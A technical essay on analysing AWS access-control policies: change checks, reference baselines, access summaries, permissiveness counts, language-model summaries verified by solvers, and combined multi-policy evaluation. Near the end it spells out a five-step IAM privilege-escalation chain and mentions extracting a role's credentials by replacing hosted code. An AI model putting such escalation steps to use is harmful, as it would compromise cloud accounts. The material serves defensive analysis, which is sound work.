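The response does not identify the new action, the resource or the people who gain access. In a worked example from AWS, the existing policy allows listing the files in a bucket and reading them. The new version adds one action, GetObjectAcl, which reads the list of people who may use a file. The response contains FAIL, the message above, and a single reason, "New access in the statement with index: 0." Index 0 is the first statement, and this policy has only one.

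Amazon's access preview, a separate feature, lists the principal, actions and resource for new access from outside an account. With CheckNoNewAccess, the user has to reread the statement to find these details. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes how the same check highlights the statement in the editor when run in the console, Amazon's web interface.

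That is adequate when the cause is a visible edit to one statement. AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* gives an example in which users may start and stop only the virtual machines labeled with their own name. The new version omits this condition, so the check fails. Anybody who looks at the statement can see that removing the condition broadened access.

The "reports" bucket would be harder. Two statements let new requests through: S3, which the company added on purpose, and S1, which nobody edited. When several statements cause a failure, the response identifies only one at a time, and Amazon recommends fixing it and repeating the check until it passes. The approver cannot do this without removing access that the company wants the contractor to have. A response identifying S3 would only confirm what the approver already knew, and one identifying S1 would send them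 to an unchanged line, when the capital letter is in S2.

The design has nonetheless spread to Huawei Cloud, which offers a check with the same name. Its sample response also contains a verdict and the index of a statement.

### Checks for named access and public access

Two related checks need no earlier version. They examine one policy and test whether it allows something that it should not.

AWS's CheckAccessNotGranted takes a policy and a list of actions, resources or both. With actions alone, it checks for those actions on every resource, and with resources alone, it checks for any action on them. PASS means that the policy allows none of the listed permissions. However, the sample message for a pass is that the policy "does not grant access to perform one or more of the listed actions", which a reader could take to mean that the policy grants the others.

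CheckNoPublicAccess takes a resource policy and a resource type, such as a storage bucket or message queue, and tests whether the policy could allow public access to that type of resource. AWS (2024) announced this check and the option to list resources in CheckAccessNotGranted. AWS's *CheckNoPublicAccess* now lists 26 supported types. In an example from AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer Update*, a policy accidentally opens a queue to everyone. The response includes the name of the statement responsible, and the check passes once the author removes the grant.

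These checks don't depend on the old policy, so they can catch an old mistake that a comparison would miss. They are also easier to understand, since "nobody may delete the audit log" is plainer than "no more access than last week". But they catch only the problems they were written for. The staff of account 111 are not the public, so the payroll leak would pass the public-access check.

The named-access check has a different problem. Its list contains actions and resources but no principals, so a user can ask whether a policy lets anyone read the payroll files, but not whether it lets anyone *other than PayrollAdmin* read them. The old "reports" policy would fail because PayrollAdmin can read those files, and the edited policy would fail in the same way.

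### Choosing the baseline

CheckNoNewAccess can fill this gap, because the "existing" policy in its input need not be one that anyone ever used. AWS publishes sample reference policies for this purpose. A typical one allows everything and then denies the access that concerns the security team. The check passes if the proposed policy allows a subset of what the reference allows, so it fails only if the proposal grants something that the reference denies. For the "reports" bucket, a reference could be:

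```
R1  allow  everyone                       read  *
R2  deny   everyone except PayrollAdmin   read  payroll/*
```

If Amazon's checks could read the invented language, they would give these results:

| Check | Old policy | Old policy plus S3 (intended) | Edited policy (with the mistake) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New access compared with the old policy | PASS | FAIL | FAIL |
| Named access: reading `payroll/` | FAIL | FAIL | FAIL |
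| Public access | PASS | PASS | PASS |
| New access compared with the reference | PASS | PASS | **FAIL** |

Only the comparison with the reference distinguishes the edit the company wanted from the one it got. This works because somebody had listed the sensitive files in advance, with the right spelling. Margrave's comparison of the grading policies needed no such list, but somebody had to read the result carefully.

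The choice of baseline matters even more over a series of changes. In another invented example, a policy lets a project team of 10 people read 10 folders, which makes 100 permitted person-folder pairs. Over the next year, the company approves 20 requests that alternate between adding one person and adding one folder. The company also keeps a fixed reference policy that lets the 15 people in the finance department read the 15 finance folders. The first five people and first five folders added to the team's policy belong to finance, and the rest do not.

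| After change | People | Folders | Allowed pairs | Gained since previous version | Gained since original | Check against fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 | – | – | PASS |
| 1 | 11 | 10 | 110 | 10 | 10 | PASS |
| 2 | 11 | 11 | 121 | 11 | 21 | PASS |
| 10 | 15 | 15 | 225 | 15 | 125 | PASS |
| 11 | 16 | 15 | 240 | 15 | 140 | **FAIL** |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 400 | 20 | 300 | **FAIL** |

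The total quadruples even though no single change adds more than 20 pairs or enlarges the existing access by more than a tenth. Each request adds only one person or one folder, but adding a person gives them access to all the folders, and adding a folder gives everyone access to it.

In a sense, the approvers saw all of this access, because any request that failed under the original version and succeeds under the last one must have begun to succeed at some step, and the comparison at that step covered it. But they saw it in 20 pieces, and nothing showed them the total. Each approval also makes the new policy the next baseline. Once somebody approves the capital letter in the "reports" policy, the staff can read the payroll files under both versions in every later comparison, so `gained` no longer includes those files.

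The comparison with the fixed reference first fails at change 11, which adds the first person from outside finance. If each policy were compared with the previous version instead, CheckNoNewAccess would fail at all 20 changes, because each one grants something, and an approver would soon learn to expect it. The failure at change 11 stands out because it follows ten passes.

The sixteenth person stands out only once, however. If the company approves that person as an exception without updating the reference, the check fails at every later change, and a failure no longer shows whether there is a new problem. The company can avoid this by removing the person or widening the reference. Widening it also lets the baseline drift, but at least somebody has to decide openly that people outside finance may read these folders.

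AWS's sample workflow for developers uses a fixed reference policy that denies one permission, PassRole, for a group of sensitive roles. PassRole lets its holder hand a role to an Amazon service, which can give the holder more privileges than they should have. When a developer proposes a change, an automated process compares the policy with the reference. If the check fails, the process posts the result as a comment beside the proposed change, so reviewers see it before they accept the change.

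AWS warns that a reference policy that denies every storage action on a sensitive bucket causes false alarms. Some storage actions, such as listing all the buckets in an account, do not apply to any particular bucket, and the check does not account for this. The check also cannot determine which accounts belong to a company's organisation, so a reference policy cannot express "nobody outside our organisation".

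A reference can also be too loose to help. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) suggests that security teams automatically approve policies that conform to their standards and inspect the others more closely. The choice of reference therefore determines which changes nobody reviews. If the reference is the previous version, a change that locks owners out of their private photos passes automatically. If it allows everything except access to the payroll files, all 20 changes to the project team's policy pass.

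## Turning the difference into statements people can read

When a change fails an automatic check, a person has to find out what access it grants. The solver can supply a witness, a single request that succeeds only under the new policy, such as `111/x` reading `payroll/` in the "reports" bucket. A witness proves that somebody gains access, but it gives little idea of how much. The solver could return the same witness whether the edit opened one folder to one employee or the whole bucket to everyone.

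Collecting more witnesses helps little. In *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies*, Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues (2022) used the solver Z3 to try to list every request that a tiny policy allowed. The policy covered two actions on two resources, one of them a pattern ending in an asterisk. With the asterisk limited to two characters, the policy allowed about 130,000 requests, and Z3 had listed 3,446 when the twenty-minute limit ran out. A readable preview therefore has to describe requests in groups.

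### From requests to findings

IAM Access Analyzer, which AWS launched in December 2019, uses a method called stratified abstraction to summarize a policy in readable statements. Backes and colleagues, who developed the method, replaced the question "is this policy correct?", which only the customer can answer, with "who has access?" The tool produces a list of findings, each a short statement that covers a set of requests. The list should include all access the policy allows, contain no finding that is wholly false, and be short. The policy is acceptable if every finding is, so customers can judge the findings one at a time, which they cannot safely do with the policy's own statements.

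Their example is the policy described earlier, with networks vpc-a and vpc-b and organisations o-1 and o-2. Nobody could list the possible requests one by one, since there are 10¹² possible account numbers alone. But the policy mentions only two networks and two organisations, so it treats all other networks alike and all other organisations alike. That leaves nine combinations:

| | o-1 | o-2 | Any other organisation |
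|---|---|---|---|
| vpc-a | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| vpc-b | allowed | denied | denied |
| Any other network | denied | allowed | denied |

The policy allows five of the nine, but a tool doesn't need to report five findings. Requests from vpc-a are allowed whatever their organisation, so one finding can replace the three in the top row. Three findings cover the whole policy: network vpc-a, organisation o-2, and network vpc-b together with organisation o-1.

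Testing every combination is also slow when a policy has many fields. The algorithm instead starts with the broadest possible finding and narrows it only when it has to:

```
queue    = [ any request ]
findings = [ ]
while the queue is not empty:
    take the first candidate c from the queue
    if the policy allows a request that fits c
       but fits no narrower version of c:
        add c to findings
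    else:
        narrow c by one step, in each field in turn,
        and queue every result that no finding covers
```

Zelkova answers the question in the middle. For the example, it does so six times:

| Candidate | Requests the solver looks for | Any allowed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any request | other network, other organisation | no | narrow it |
| vpc-a | vpc-a, other organisation | yes | keep |
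| vpc-b | vpc-b, other organisation | no | narrow it |
| o-1 | other network, o-1 | no | narrow it |
| o-2 | other network, o-2 | yes | keep |
| vpc-b and o-1 | vpc-b, o-1 | yes | keep |

Before the last query, narrowing vpc-b and o-1 also produces vpc-b with o-2 and vpc-a with o-1. The algorithm skips both because the findings for o-2 and vpc-a already cover them.

A field can be narrowed from "any" to a single value in several steps. For principals, the steps can go from anyone to everyone in account 123, then to one user in that account. The method requires only that any two patterns for a field either be nested or have nothing in common, so that the patterns form a tree.

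Backes and colleagues prove that the resulting list, Σ, has three properties. γ(*p*) is, as before, the set of requests that the policy allows, and γ(Σ) is the set of requests that fit at least one finding in Σ.

- Coverage means that γ(*p*) ⊆ γ(Σ), so every allowed request fits some finding. Without the finding for vpc-b and o-1, the list would not cover the policy.
- A finding is irreducible if the policy allows some request that fits it and fits none of its narrower versions. "Any request" covers every policy, but here it is reducible.
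- The list is minimal if removing any finding would make γ(Σ) smaller. Adding "vpc-a and o-1" to a list that already contains "vpc-a" would break this.

Backes and colleagues tested the method on the 165 harder policies mentioned earlier, each with at least ten possible findings. The algorithm took less than 430 milliseconds per finding on all but one policy, which took 2,267. It reported at most half of the possible findings for 85% of the policies, and at most a fifth for 64%. For the median policy, it made queries for 22% of the possible findings, but it had to search the whole space for 15% of the policies.

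So the method is fast enough to run on every change. It is less clear whether the summaries are short enough to read, because the evaluation only compares the number of findings in a summary with the number possible. A policy with 200 possible findings could produce 100 and still count among the 85%.

### What a safe summary overstates

The finding for organisation o-2 covers requests from o-2 over vpc-b, which the policy denies, as Backes and colleagues mention in a footnote. This happens because the algorithm kept the finding after testing o-2 on other networks and never tested o-2 on vpc-b. An irreducible finding guarantees only that some of the requests it covers succeed.

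Overstating the access a policy grants is a tolerable error when somebody reviews that policy alone. They may worry about access that does not exist, but they will not miss any real access. The error becomes serious when somebody compares a summary of the old policy with a summary of the new one.

For the old policy on the "reports" bucket, the algorithm tries the candidate "account 111 can read any file" and keeps it because ordinary staff can read files outside `payroll/`. This one finding is the whole summary, and it already covers the payroll files even though S2 denies them to almost everyone. For the new policy, the algorithm keeps the same finding and adds one for account 222 and the q3 files. An approver who compares the two summaries would see the contractor's access as the only change and miss the payroll leak.

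The remedy is to summarise the difference itself. The algorithm only ever asks whether some request fits a candidate and satisfies a formula, so it should work equally well on `gained` and `lost`. Applied to the "reports" edit by hand, it gives:

```
gained   account 111 can read names beginning payroll/
gained   account 222 can read names beginning q3
lost     account 111 can no longer read names beginning Payroll/
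```

An approver would almost certainly notice the payroll leak. The lines slightly overstate the change, though, because PayrollAdmin in account 111 could always read the payroll files and can still read files whose names begin with `Payroll/`.

A preview can safely overstate the access a change grants, but not the access it revokes. Suppose the company had made a change to take access away from PayrollAdmin. An approver would take a line like the last one as confirmation that the change had worked, even though PayrollAdmin still had the access. A safe list of lost access would have to include only groups in which nobody keeps any.

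### Access previews

Access Analyzer normally reports on policies already in force. An access preview produces the same kind of findings for a proposed policy before anyone applies it. AWS's *Previewing access with IAM Access Analyzer APIs* describes how a user submits the proposed settings for a new or existing resource and then retrieves the findings. Each one carries a label that compares it with the current findings:

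- New: the change would introduce this access.
- Unchanged: the finding already exists and would stay as it is.
- Changed: the finding already exists, but its status would change.

A finding's status can be active, archived or resolved. Users archive a finding when the access is intended, and a finding becomes resolved when the policy no longer grants the access. A finding labelled Changed that is active now and resolved in the preview therefore describes access that the proposal would remove. For storage buckets, AWS's *AccessPreviewFinding* adds a field that identifies how the access is granted.

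AWS's guide lists five resource types that users can preview: storage buckets, encryption keys, roles, message queues and stored secrets. AWS (2022) announced preview support for six more in its programming interface, and AWS's *Configuration* lists database tables, disk snapshots and repositories of software images among the accepted types. A preview finding can concern any of seventeen resource types.

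A preview shows the effect of the proposal as submitted, which may not be the change the user intended. If the user leaves out the policy of an existing bucket, the preview uses the current policy. If the user supplies an empty policy, the preview treats this as deleting the current one. A script that sends an empty string by mistake would therefore get a preview of the policy's deletion.

If previews could read the invented language, the "reports" edit would produce one new finding:

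| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Change type | New |
| Preview status | Active |
| Principal | account 222 |
| Action | read |
| Resource | the "reports" bucket |
| Public | no |

The resource field identifies the bucket, and no other field seems suited to recording that the contractor can read only names beginning with `q3`. The finding would therefore make the contractor's access look broader than it is.

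The payroll leak would not appear in the preview, because previews cover only public access and access from other accounts, and the staff who can now read the salaries belong to the account that owns the bucket. The approver would see one accurate, expected finding, even though the change opened the payroll files to the whole company. Previews suit an approver who is worried about outsiders, but a clean result does not rule out new access within the account.

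### The one-word verdict "public"

The shortest summary of a policy is a single word, such as "public". AWS's Block Public Access feature uses this label to prevent customers from accidentally attaching a public policy to a resource. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) explains the definition of "public", which had to match customers' intuitions, be precise enough for a solver, and work without any extra information from the customer.

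Because of that last requirement, Zelkova has to infer from the policy alone whom the customer trusts. An account, network or user that the policy names individually counts as trusted, and a policy that grants access to anyone else is public. By this definition neither version of the "reports" policy is public, since S3 names account 222. Mistyping the account number would not change this result, because the stranger's account would then count as trusted.

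AWS uses a separate rule for network addresses, under which a policy is public if it admits more than 2²⁴ (16,777,216) of them. That is the size of the largest block that a single organisation owns. If every address counted as a separate outsider, a policy that admitted only a large company's own network would look public. If every listed range were trusted, a policy could list hundreds of ranges and admit the entire internet without being classed as public.

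Zelkova then has to count addresses, which solvers do badly. D'Antoni and colleagues avoid most of the counting by sorting addresses into classes that the policy treats identically. In their example, one statement allows a user called Alice in from 14.0.0.0/7, another allows Bob in from 20.0.0.0/7, and a third denies everything from 14.0.0.0/8. The names do not make Alice and Bob trusted, because AWS does not assign user names as it does account numbers. The solver tests one address from each class:

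| Class | Addresses in it | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| 14.0.0.0/8 | 16,777,216 | no |
| 15.0.0.0/8 | 16,777,216 | yes, for Alice |
| 20.0.0.0/7 | 33,554,432 | yes, for Bob |

The allowed classes add up to 50,331,648 addresses, so the policy is public. On 700,000 policies that contained network addresses, this method returned a verdict within AWS's three-second limit 99.999% of the time.

Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Without Bob's statement, the policy would admit exactly 16,777,216 addresses and would not be public. Allowing one more address would make it public but would hardly change the risk. The classification is useful because AWS can apply it automatically to millions of customers, most of whom would agree with it in the clear cases.

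### Counting the requests

A number could show *how much* more a new policy allows, which neither a verdict nor a witness does. Eiers and colleagues define the permissiveness of a policy as the number of requests in γ(*p*), and their tool, Quacky, calculates it. Names can be any length, so Quacky first sets a maximum. It then builds an automaton, the kind of machine Zelkova's regular-expression solver uses, and counts the paths that lead to acceptance. To compare two policies, it counts the solutions to `gained` and `lost` separately.

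The example that Eiers and colleagues use to motivate this is a real mistake. In December 2021, AWS updated the policy for its own automated support systems and accidentally allowed them to read the contents of customers' stored files, an action called GetObject. A bot published the altered text, several people who knew AWS well raised the alarm, and AWS removed the action. For simplified versions of the three policies, with names of up to 100 characters, Quacky gives these counts:

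| Version | Actions allowed | Requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 24 | 4.09 × 10¹³⁸ |
| With GetObject | 47 | 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ |
| After the correction | 46 | 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵ |

Eiers and colleagues write that GetObject increases permissiveness by almost an order of magnitude, but their figures show an increase of a quarter. The whole update multiplied the count by more than 10⁶⁶, and nearly all of that increase remained after the correction. An approver watching only the count would conclude that the correction hardly mattered. The count distinguishes GetObject from a harmless action, since removing DescribeJob instead would have left it at 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵. Still, a plain list of the added actions would have been more useful to anyone who knew what GetObject does.

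The counts are so large because they include every possible name, whether or not a file has it. In another of their examples, names can have up to 20 characters from a set of 66, which gives 2.50 × 10³⁶ possible names. Raising the limit to 30 characters would multiply the count by more than 10¹⁸, even if the policy stayed the same.

Counting possible names also gives more weight to short prefixes. In the "reports" bucket, the contractor's intended access is `q3*`, which leaves six more characters free than `payroll/*`, the pattern that exposes everyone's salaries. The intended access therefore covers 66⁶, or about 83 billion, times as many names as the leak.

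Counts become meaningful when they refer to things that exist. Eiers and colleagues point out that if a user adds the known resources as a constraint, Quacky will count only those. An approver can use a statement like "Staff can read 340 more files." A count can also expose a stray wildcard if the policy's author knows what the number should be. One policy from a help forum was meant to admit a specific set of users, but Quacky counted 8.39 × 10¹⁰ permitted user identifiers. Removing one wildcard reduced the count to two.

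The analysis is fairly fast. On 41 policies from AWS's help forums, it took less than a second on average for storage policies and about ten seconds for virtual machine policies. *Quacky* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to Google Cloud's policies. *Quantitative Policy Repair for Access Control on the Cloud* (Eiers, Sankaran and Bultan, 2023) describes a program that tightens a policy until the count falls below a chosen limit, while still allowing a list of required requests. The list matters as much as the limit, because narrowing `q3*` would meet a limit on possible names far more easily than closing the payroll folder would.

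### Language models: wording access or inferring it

A language model can describe a policy in plain English without a solver. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, tested such descriptions on 587 AWS policies, most of them altered copies of the 41 forum policies. Each model explained a policy. In a fresh session, a model then wrote a new policy from the explanation alone and explained that one too. The models also predicted whether the original policy would allow each of 20 requests. It allowed half of them.

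For models that reason step by step before answering, the first and second explanations were 91% to 96% similar. But the same models predicted only 59% to 68% of the outcomes correctly, when guessing would have scored about 50%. The best model, Grok 3, rewrote policies that were equivalent to the originals 94% of the time, while the lowest rate for a reasoning model was 36%.

The similarity score compares a model's explanations only with each other, so a model that made the same mistake about a policy twice would score well. The predictions are therefore the better test of whether a model can correctly determine what a policy allows. Newer models may well do much better than those of 2025, but an approver would still have to work out the access some other way to tell a correct explanation from a fluent but wrong one.

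Vatsa and colleagues therefore give the model a smaller job. Their tool, PolicySummarizer, works out the access first:

1. It translates the policy into a formula and builds an automaton that accepts exactly the allowed requests.
2. It keeps only the part about resources and converts it into a regular expression, which is exact but often unreadable. For a policy that publishes one musician's songs and lyrics, the expression has over 4,000 characters.
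3. A language model rewrites the expression in a shorter form.
4. The tool counts the names that the two expressions have in common and divides by the number that either one covers.
5. If this similarity falls below a threshold set by the user, the tool discards the model's version and returns the long one.

For the musician's policy, the model reduced the expression to two short patterns with a similarity of 1.0. Across 546 AWS policies, the short version matched exactly in 497 cases and had no or negligible overlap in 27. The check catches these failures, which a reader could not spot.

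The model did much worse when it had to infer the access from examples. Given 1,000 witnesses from Z3 for each of the 41 original policies, it produced patterns with an average similarity of 0.32. With 1,000 names sampled from the exact expression, the average rose to 0.89. Even a large set of witnesses is therefore a poor basis for a description if the solver picks unrepresentative ones.

PolicySummarizer can also describe a change by applying the same steps to `gained` and `lost`. The model's description of gained access was exact in 298 of 340 cases, but in 25 it had essentially nothing in common with the access actually gained. Descriptions of lost access were more accurate, with 88 of 91 exact.

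A summary can pass a high similarity threshold and still omit access that the change grants. Suppose the model summarised the gains in the "reports" bucket as `q3*` and left out `payroll/*`. The similarity score counts possible names, and there are 83 billion times as many q3 names as payroll names, so the score would differ from 1 by about one part in 83 billion. A threshold of 0.99 would accept this summary. Vatsa and colleagues recommend a threshold of exactly 1.0 for high-assurance reviews, and no lower threshold seems defensible for summaries of a policy change.

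The check works because the model outputs a regular expression, and a program can count the names it matches. If a model turned the result into an English sentence, there would be nothing to count, and the approver would again have to trust the model's reading. When findings are already short, a fixed sentence with blanks for the principal, action and resource avoids this problem because it needs no model. Such a template cannot shorten a 4,000-character expression, though, so in that case the approver gets the model's regular expression and has to know the notation to read it.

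## Access that depends on several policies at once

The "reports" example has so far assumed that one policy decides every request. AWS may apply six kinds of policy to a single request, and in a real account both the payroll leak and the contractor's access would depend on policies that nobody edited. A tool that analyses only the bucket's policy can therefore be wrong about who can read a file, even if it analyses that policy correctly.

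### Six kinds of policy

Of the six kinds of policy, only the resource and identity policies described earlier grant access. The other four limit it. In AWS, an organisation is a group of accounts under common management. A service control policy limits what principals in part of an organisation can do, and a resource control policy limits what anyone can do to the resources there. A permissions boundary limits a single user or role, and a session policy limits a single temporary session.

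Shevrin and Margalit (2023), in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, condensed AWS's published rules into a formula that covers all but session and resource control policies. In simplified form, each name below means "a policy of this kind allows the request":

```
same account        service control ∧ (resource ∨ (identity ∧ boundary))
different accounts  service control ∧ resource ∧ identity ∧ boundary
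```

A principal without a boundary passes that test automatically, and an explicit deny in any policy still blocks the request.

Within one account, permission from either the resource's side or the principal's side is usually enough. AWS lists two exceptions, roles and encryption keys, whose own policies must allow access explicitly. Access between accounts needs permission from both sides. AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* calls the account that holds the resource the "trusting account" and the account that holds the principal the "trusted account".

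### The Ace role and the Photo bucket

Barnett, D’Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, show why a tool cannot analyse each policy separately and then combine the answers. A role called Ace, in account 111, asks to read a file in a bucket called Photo, in account 222. (The "reports" example is the other way round, since account 111 owns that bucket.) The table shows three combinations of policies, what Zelkova concludes about Ace's request from each policy alone, and what AWS really decides:

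| | Photo's policy | Ace's policy | Zelkova on Photo's policy | Zelkova on Ace's policy | Real decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | allows account 111 | none | no | no | denied |
| B | none | allows reading Photo | no | yes | denied |
| C | allows account 111 | allows reading Photo | no | yes | **allowed** |

Zelkova gives the same pair of answers in rows B and C, but AWS denies the request in B and allows it in C. No rule that combines those answers using and, or and not can match both decisions, so the tool needs information that the answers don't contain.

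That information is about delegation. In AWS, a bucket policy that names account 111 refers to the account's administrator. Zelkova compares "111" with "111/Ace" and correctly reports that the policy does not name Ace. But the administrator can pass the permission on to roles in the account, and in row C does so through Ace's own policy.

AWS's authorisation engine, the program that decides real requests, therefore evaluates Photo's policy twice, once with Ace as the principal and once with account 111. The request succeeds if Ace's own policy allows it, at least one evaluation of Photo's policy allows it, and none of the three evaluations finds an explicit deny. In row A, Photo's policy allows account 111, but nobody in that account has passed the permission on.

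A policy that denies an account blocks every user in it, but a policy that allows an account lets users in only if the account's administrator also grants them access. AWS's *Examples of policies for delegating access* describes a bucket policy that denies a whole account, while that account's administrator writes a policy allowing one of its users in. The user is still denied.

These rules also affect who gains access in the payroll leak. S1 names account 111, so under AWS's rules an employee could read a file only if their own identity policy also allowed it. The original S2 blocked the payroll files whatever those identity policies contained, and the capital letter removed the block. So the only people who gain access are employees whose identity policies already allow it. That could be nobody or the whole staff, and you can't tell which from the bucket's policy alone.

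### IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer

Barnett and colleagues at AWS built IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, a tool that translates a whole set of policies into one formula. They rejected two simpler sources for the translation, the engine's code and the public documentation. The code handles about a billion requests per second and is written for speed, so translating it directly would produce formulas that are hard for people to read and for solvers to solve. The documentation is easier to read, but its structure doesn't follow the code closely enough for anyone to check one against the other.

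Their compromise is a small modelling language whose programs follow the engine's code line by line. Apart from ordinary logic, it has three building blocks. One tests the principal's name, another tests its type, such as user or role, and the third gives Zelkova a single policy together with a principal, action and resource. The part of the program for Ace's request looks roughly like this, with explicit denies left out:

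```
own       = principal is 111/Ace
            ∧ Ace's policy allows (111/Ace, a, r)
direct    = Photo's policy allows (111/Ace, a, r)
delegated = principal is a role or a user
            ∧ Photo's policy allows (111, a, r)

result    = own ∧ (direct ∨ delegated)
```

The language expresses delegation by changing the principal between calls to Zelkova. More complicated principals, such as assumed-role sessions, need longer chains of delegation, which the full language also covers.

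The action *a* and resource *r* stay the same in every call. Suppose Ace's policy allowed only `Photo/cats/*` and Photo's policy allowed account 111 only `Photo/dogs/*`. Each policy on its own would let Ace read some files, but no file is allowed by both. Because the formulas share *r*, the solver has to find one file that satisfies them all, and it correctly finds none.

### Testing the model against the engine and the manual

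To check the model, Barnett and colleagues compared it with the engine and with a third program they wrote from the public documentation. Because randomly generated policies would mostly have been meaningless, they generated every combination of policy types and, for each policy, every combination of allowing, denying by default, or explicitly denying the principals involved. This produced about 1,500 test cases.

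The model and the engine agreed on all the tests. This is good evidence that the model combines policies correctly, but the tests do not check how Zelkova interprets the text of each policy, which the researchers took as settled after years of use. Agreement on tests is also not a proof like SymCert's for Cedar. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because the engine's code is closed.

The program based on the documentation was wrong in two unusual cases, and Amazon has since corrected the documentation. One case involved NotPrincipal, which makes a statement apply to everyone except the principals it names. The documentation now warns customers not to use NotPrincipal in a deny statement for users or roles that have a permissions boundary. S2 is a deny for everyone except PayrollAdmin, so a company that wrote it in AWS's language using NotPrincipal would have to check whether PayrollAdmin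 had a boundary.

Anyone outside Amazon building an analyser must rely on the documentation and could inherit any gaps in it. Shevrin and Margalit took their formula from AWS's published flowchart, and they checked every attack their tool found by running it in a test account.

Analysing the extra policies added little time. On one million randomly chosen requests, the median response took 182 milliseconds and 99% took less than 349 milliseconds. An internal security tool had combined policies by its own method before sending them to Zelkova. On 3,819 of that tool's requests, the new analyser gave the same answers and took about 100 milliseconds longer on average. The tool's owners still switched to the analyser, because its rules for combining policies had been tested and it could handle more kinds of policy.

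### Checking organisation-wide changes

Service control policies grant nothing themselves, but loosening one can still expand access, so a preview has to combine them with the policies they restrict. Suppose a company's service control policy denies deleting audit logs, and 40 roles have identity policies that allow deleting anything. Removing the deny lets all 40 roles delete the logs, and an analysis of the service control policy alone could not identify those roles. Adding a deny carries the opposite risk, because it might stop a nightly clean-up job that depends on the permission.

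An internal Amazon tool checks changes to Amazon's own service control policies before anyone applies them. It sends the proposed policies to IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer along with the identity policies of the principals concerned. The analyser checks whether the change would permit access that should never exist or block access that applications need. CheckNoNewAccess, the customer check described earlier, detects only gains of access and examines only one policy at a time.

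Someone still has to specify which access should never exist and which access the applications need. The tool's existence shows that such a check is practical, but Barnett and colleagues do not report how many bad changes it has stopped, so it is unclear how much it helps.

### Internal access findings

In June 2025, AWS (2025) released a related tool called internal access findings. A customer selects important storage buckets, database tables or database snapshots, and the tool lists every user and role in the customer's account or organisation that can reach them. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* explains that the tool evaluates resource policies, identity policies, permissions boundaries and both kinds of control policy, leaving out only session policies. The tool does not work for organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles.

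Access previews missed the payroll leak because they cover only outsiders. The tool covers insiders, but it doesn't preview changes. According to AWS, it analyzes policies already in force once a day, so a finding may arrive up to a day after the staff could first open the salary files.

The leak might also be hard to spot in the findings. Many employees could already read other files in the "reports" bucket, so they would already be listed as readers. The tool creates a new finding when a known principal gets different permissions or conditions, but a finding's details are the allowed actions and their conditions. Here the action is still reading, and only the range of file names grows.

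### Who in account 222 can read the q3 files

Analysis within the company cannot list who has the contractor's access, because S3 allows account 222 and the contractor's administrators decide who in that account gets the permission. The AWS documentation on findings says the tool has no information about the users, roles or service control policies in an outside account. AWS gives two reasons, which are customer privacy and that a customer should know about possible outside access even if nobody can use it yet.

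A principal can delegate only the access it has, so the contractor's administrators cannot give anyone access to the payroll files. The approver therefore knows which files the change exposes, but not who will get access to them.

AWS also lets a bucket policy name a particular user or role in the other account. If S3 named a role such as `222/Analyst`, other roles in the contractor's account would get nothing. But the role's trust policy determines who may take on the role, and AWS's *Cross account resource access in IAM* describes trust policies that let principals from a different account do so. The contractor could therefore let a subcontractor in account 333 take on `222/Analyst` without any change to the company's policy.

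### Permissions that lead to further permissions

The `222/Analyst` example involves two requests, one to assume the role and one to read the file. Everything before it concerned direct access, meaning what a principal can do with a single request under the current policies. Some permissions matter mainly because they let the holder obtain others.

Taking on a role is the simplest case. The PassRole permission described earlier is another, because the service that receives the role acts with the role's permissions, and somebody who can also control what the service does can use them. Shevrin and Margalit describe how an attacker who is allowed to replace the code of a small program hosted by AWS can make it print the credentials of the role it runs under. The right to edit policies is the most powerful of these permissions, since its holder can grant nearly anything.

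Their main example has a role called `dept2/Admin` and a bucket called `classified`. The role may perform any role-related action on roles whose names begin with `dept2/`, except on itself. The bucket's policy allows `dept1` roles to read its files and denies everyone else. Both policies look careful, but a person who controls `dept2/Admin` can read the files in five steps:

1. Create a new role whose name begins with `dept2/`.
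2. Write a policy for the new role that allows every storage action, including changing bucket policies.
3. Take on the new role.
4. Delete the bucket's policy, including its deny statement.
5. Read the files.

An effective-permission tool would correctly report that `dept2/Admin` cannot currently read the `classified` files. Banning the role from editing itself does not stop it from gaining access later, because it can create another role and edit that one.

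### Searching for chains of steps

A natural way to look for such chains is to draw a graph with a point for each principal and resource and an arrow wherever one can control another. An attack is a path along the arrows. One early model of this kind has rules for taking another party's rights, granting one's own, creating new objects and removing rights. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a computer-security textbook, credits Jones, Lipton and Snyder with showing in 1976 that security in such a system can be decided in time proportional to the system's size.

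Searching for attack paths is simplest when each step only adds to what the attacker can do. AWS policies do not guarantee this, because a policy can allow one thing and deny another. An attacker may therefore have to give up a permission in one step to gain a better one later.

Shevrin and Margalit therefore used model checking, which explores how a system's state can change from step to step. In their model, the state records which roles and other resources exist, whether somebody has rewritten or deleted each policy, and whose credentials the attacker holds. Each dangerous action has a rule that determines the next state. For example, creating a role makes it available, and taking on a role adds its credentials to those the attacker holds.

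The model checker writes a formula that is true if the attacker can reach a target, such as reading a `classified` file, in one step. If the solver finds no solution, the checker tries two steps, then three, up to a fixed limit. A solution gives the attack as a list of actions. The model stays manageable because it assumes that an attacker who rewrites a policy would make it as permissive as possible, so it does not need to represent the new policy's text. It also allows only a fixed number of new roles.

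In accounts with 200 to 700 resources, the checker took under 40 seconds to find attacks of one to five steps that the researchers had planted. It took longer to search several accounts together, finding a planted two-step attack in 63 seconds with ten accounts and in 389 seconds with eighty. The figure in the paper's abstract, under a minute for tens of accounts, is therefore a little optimistic.

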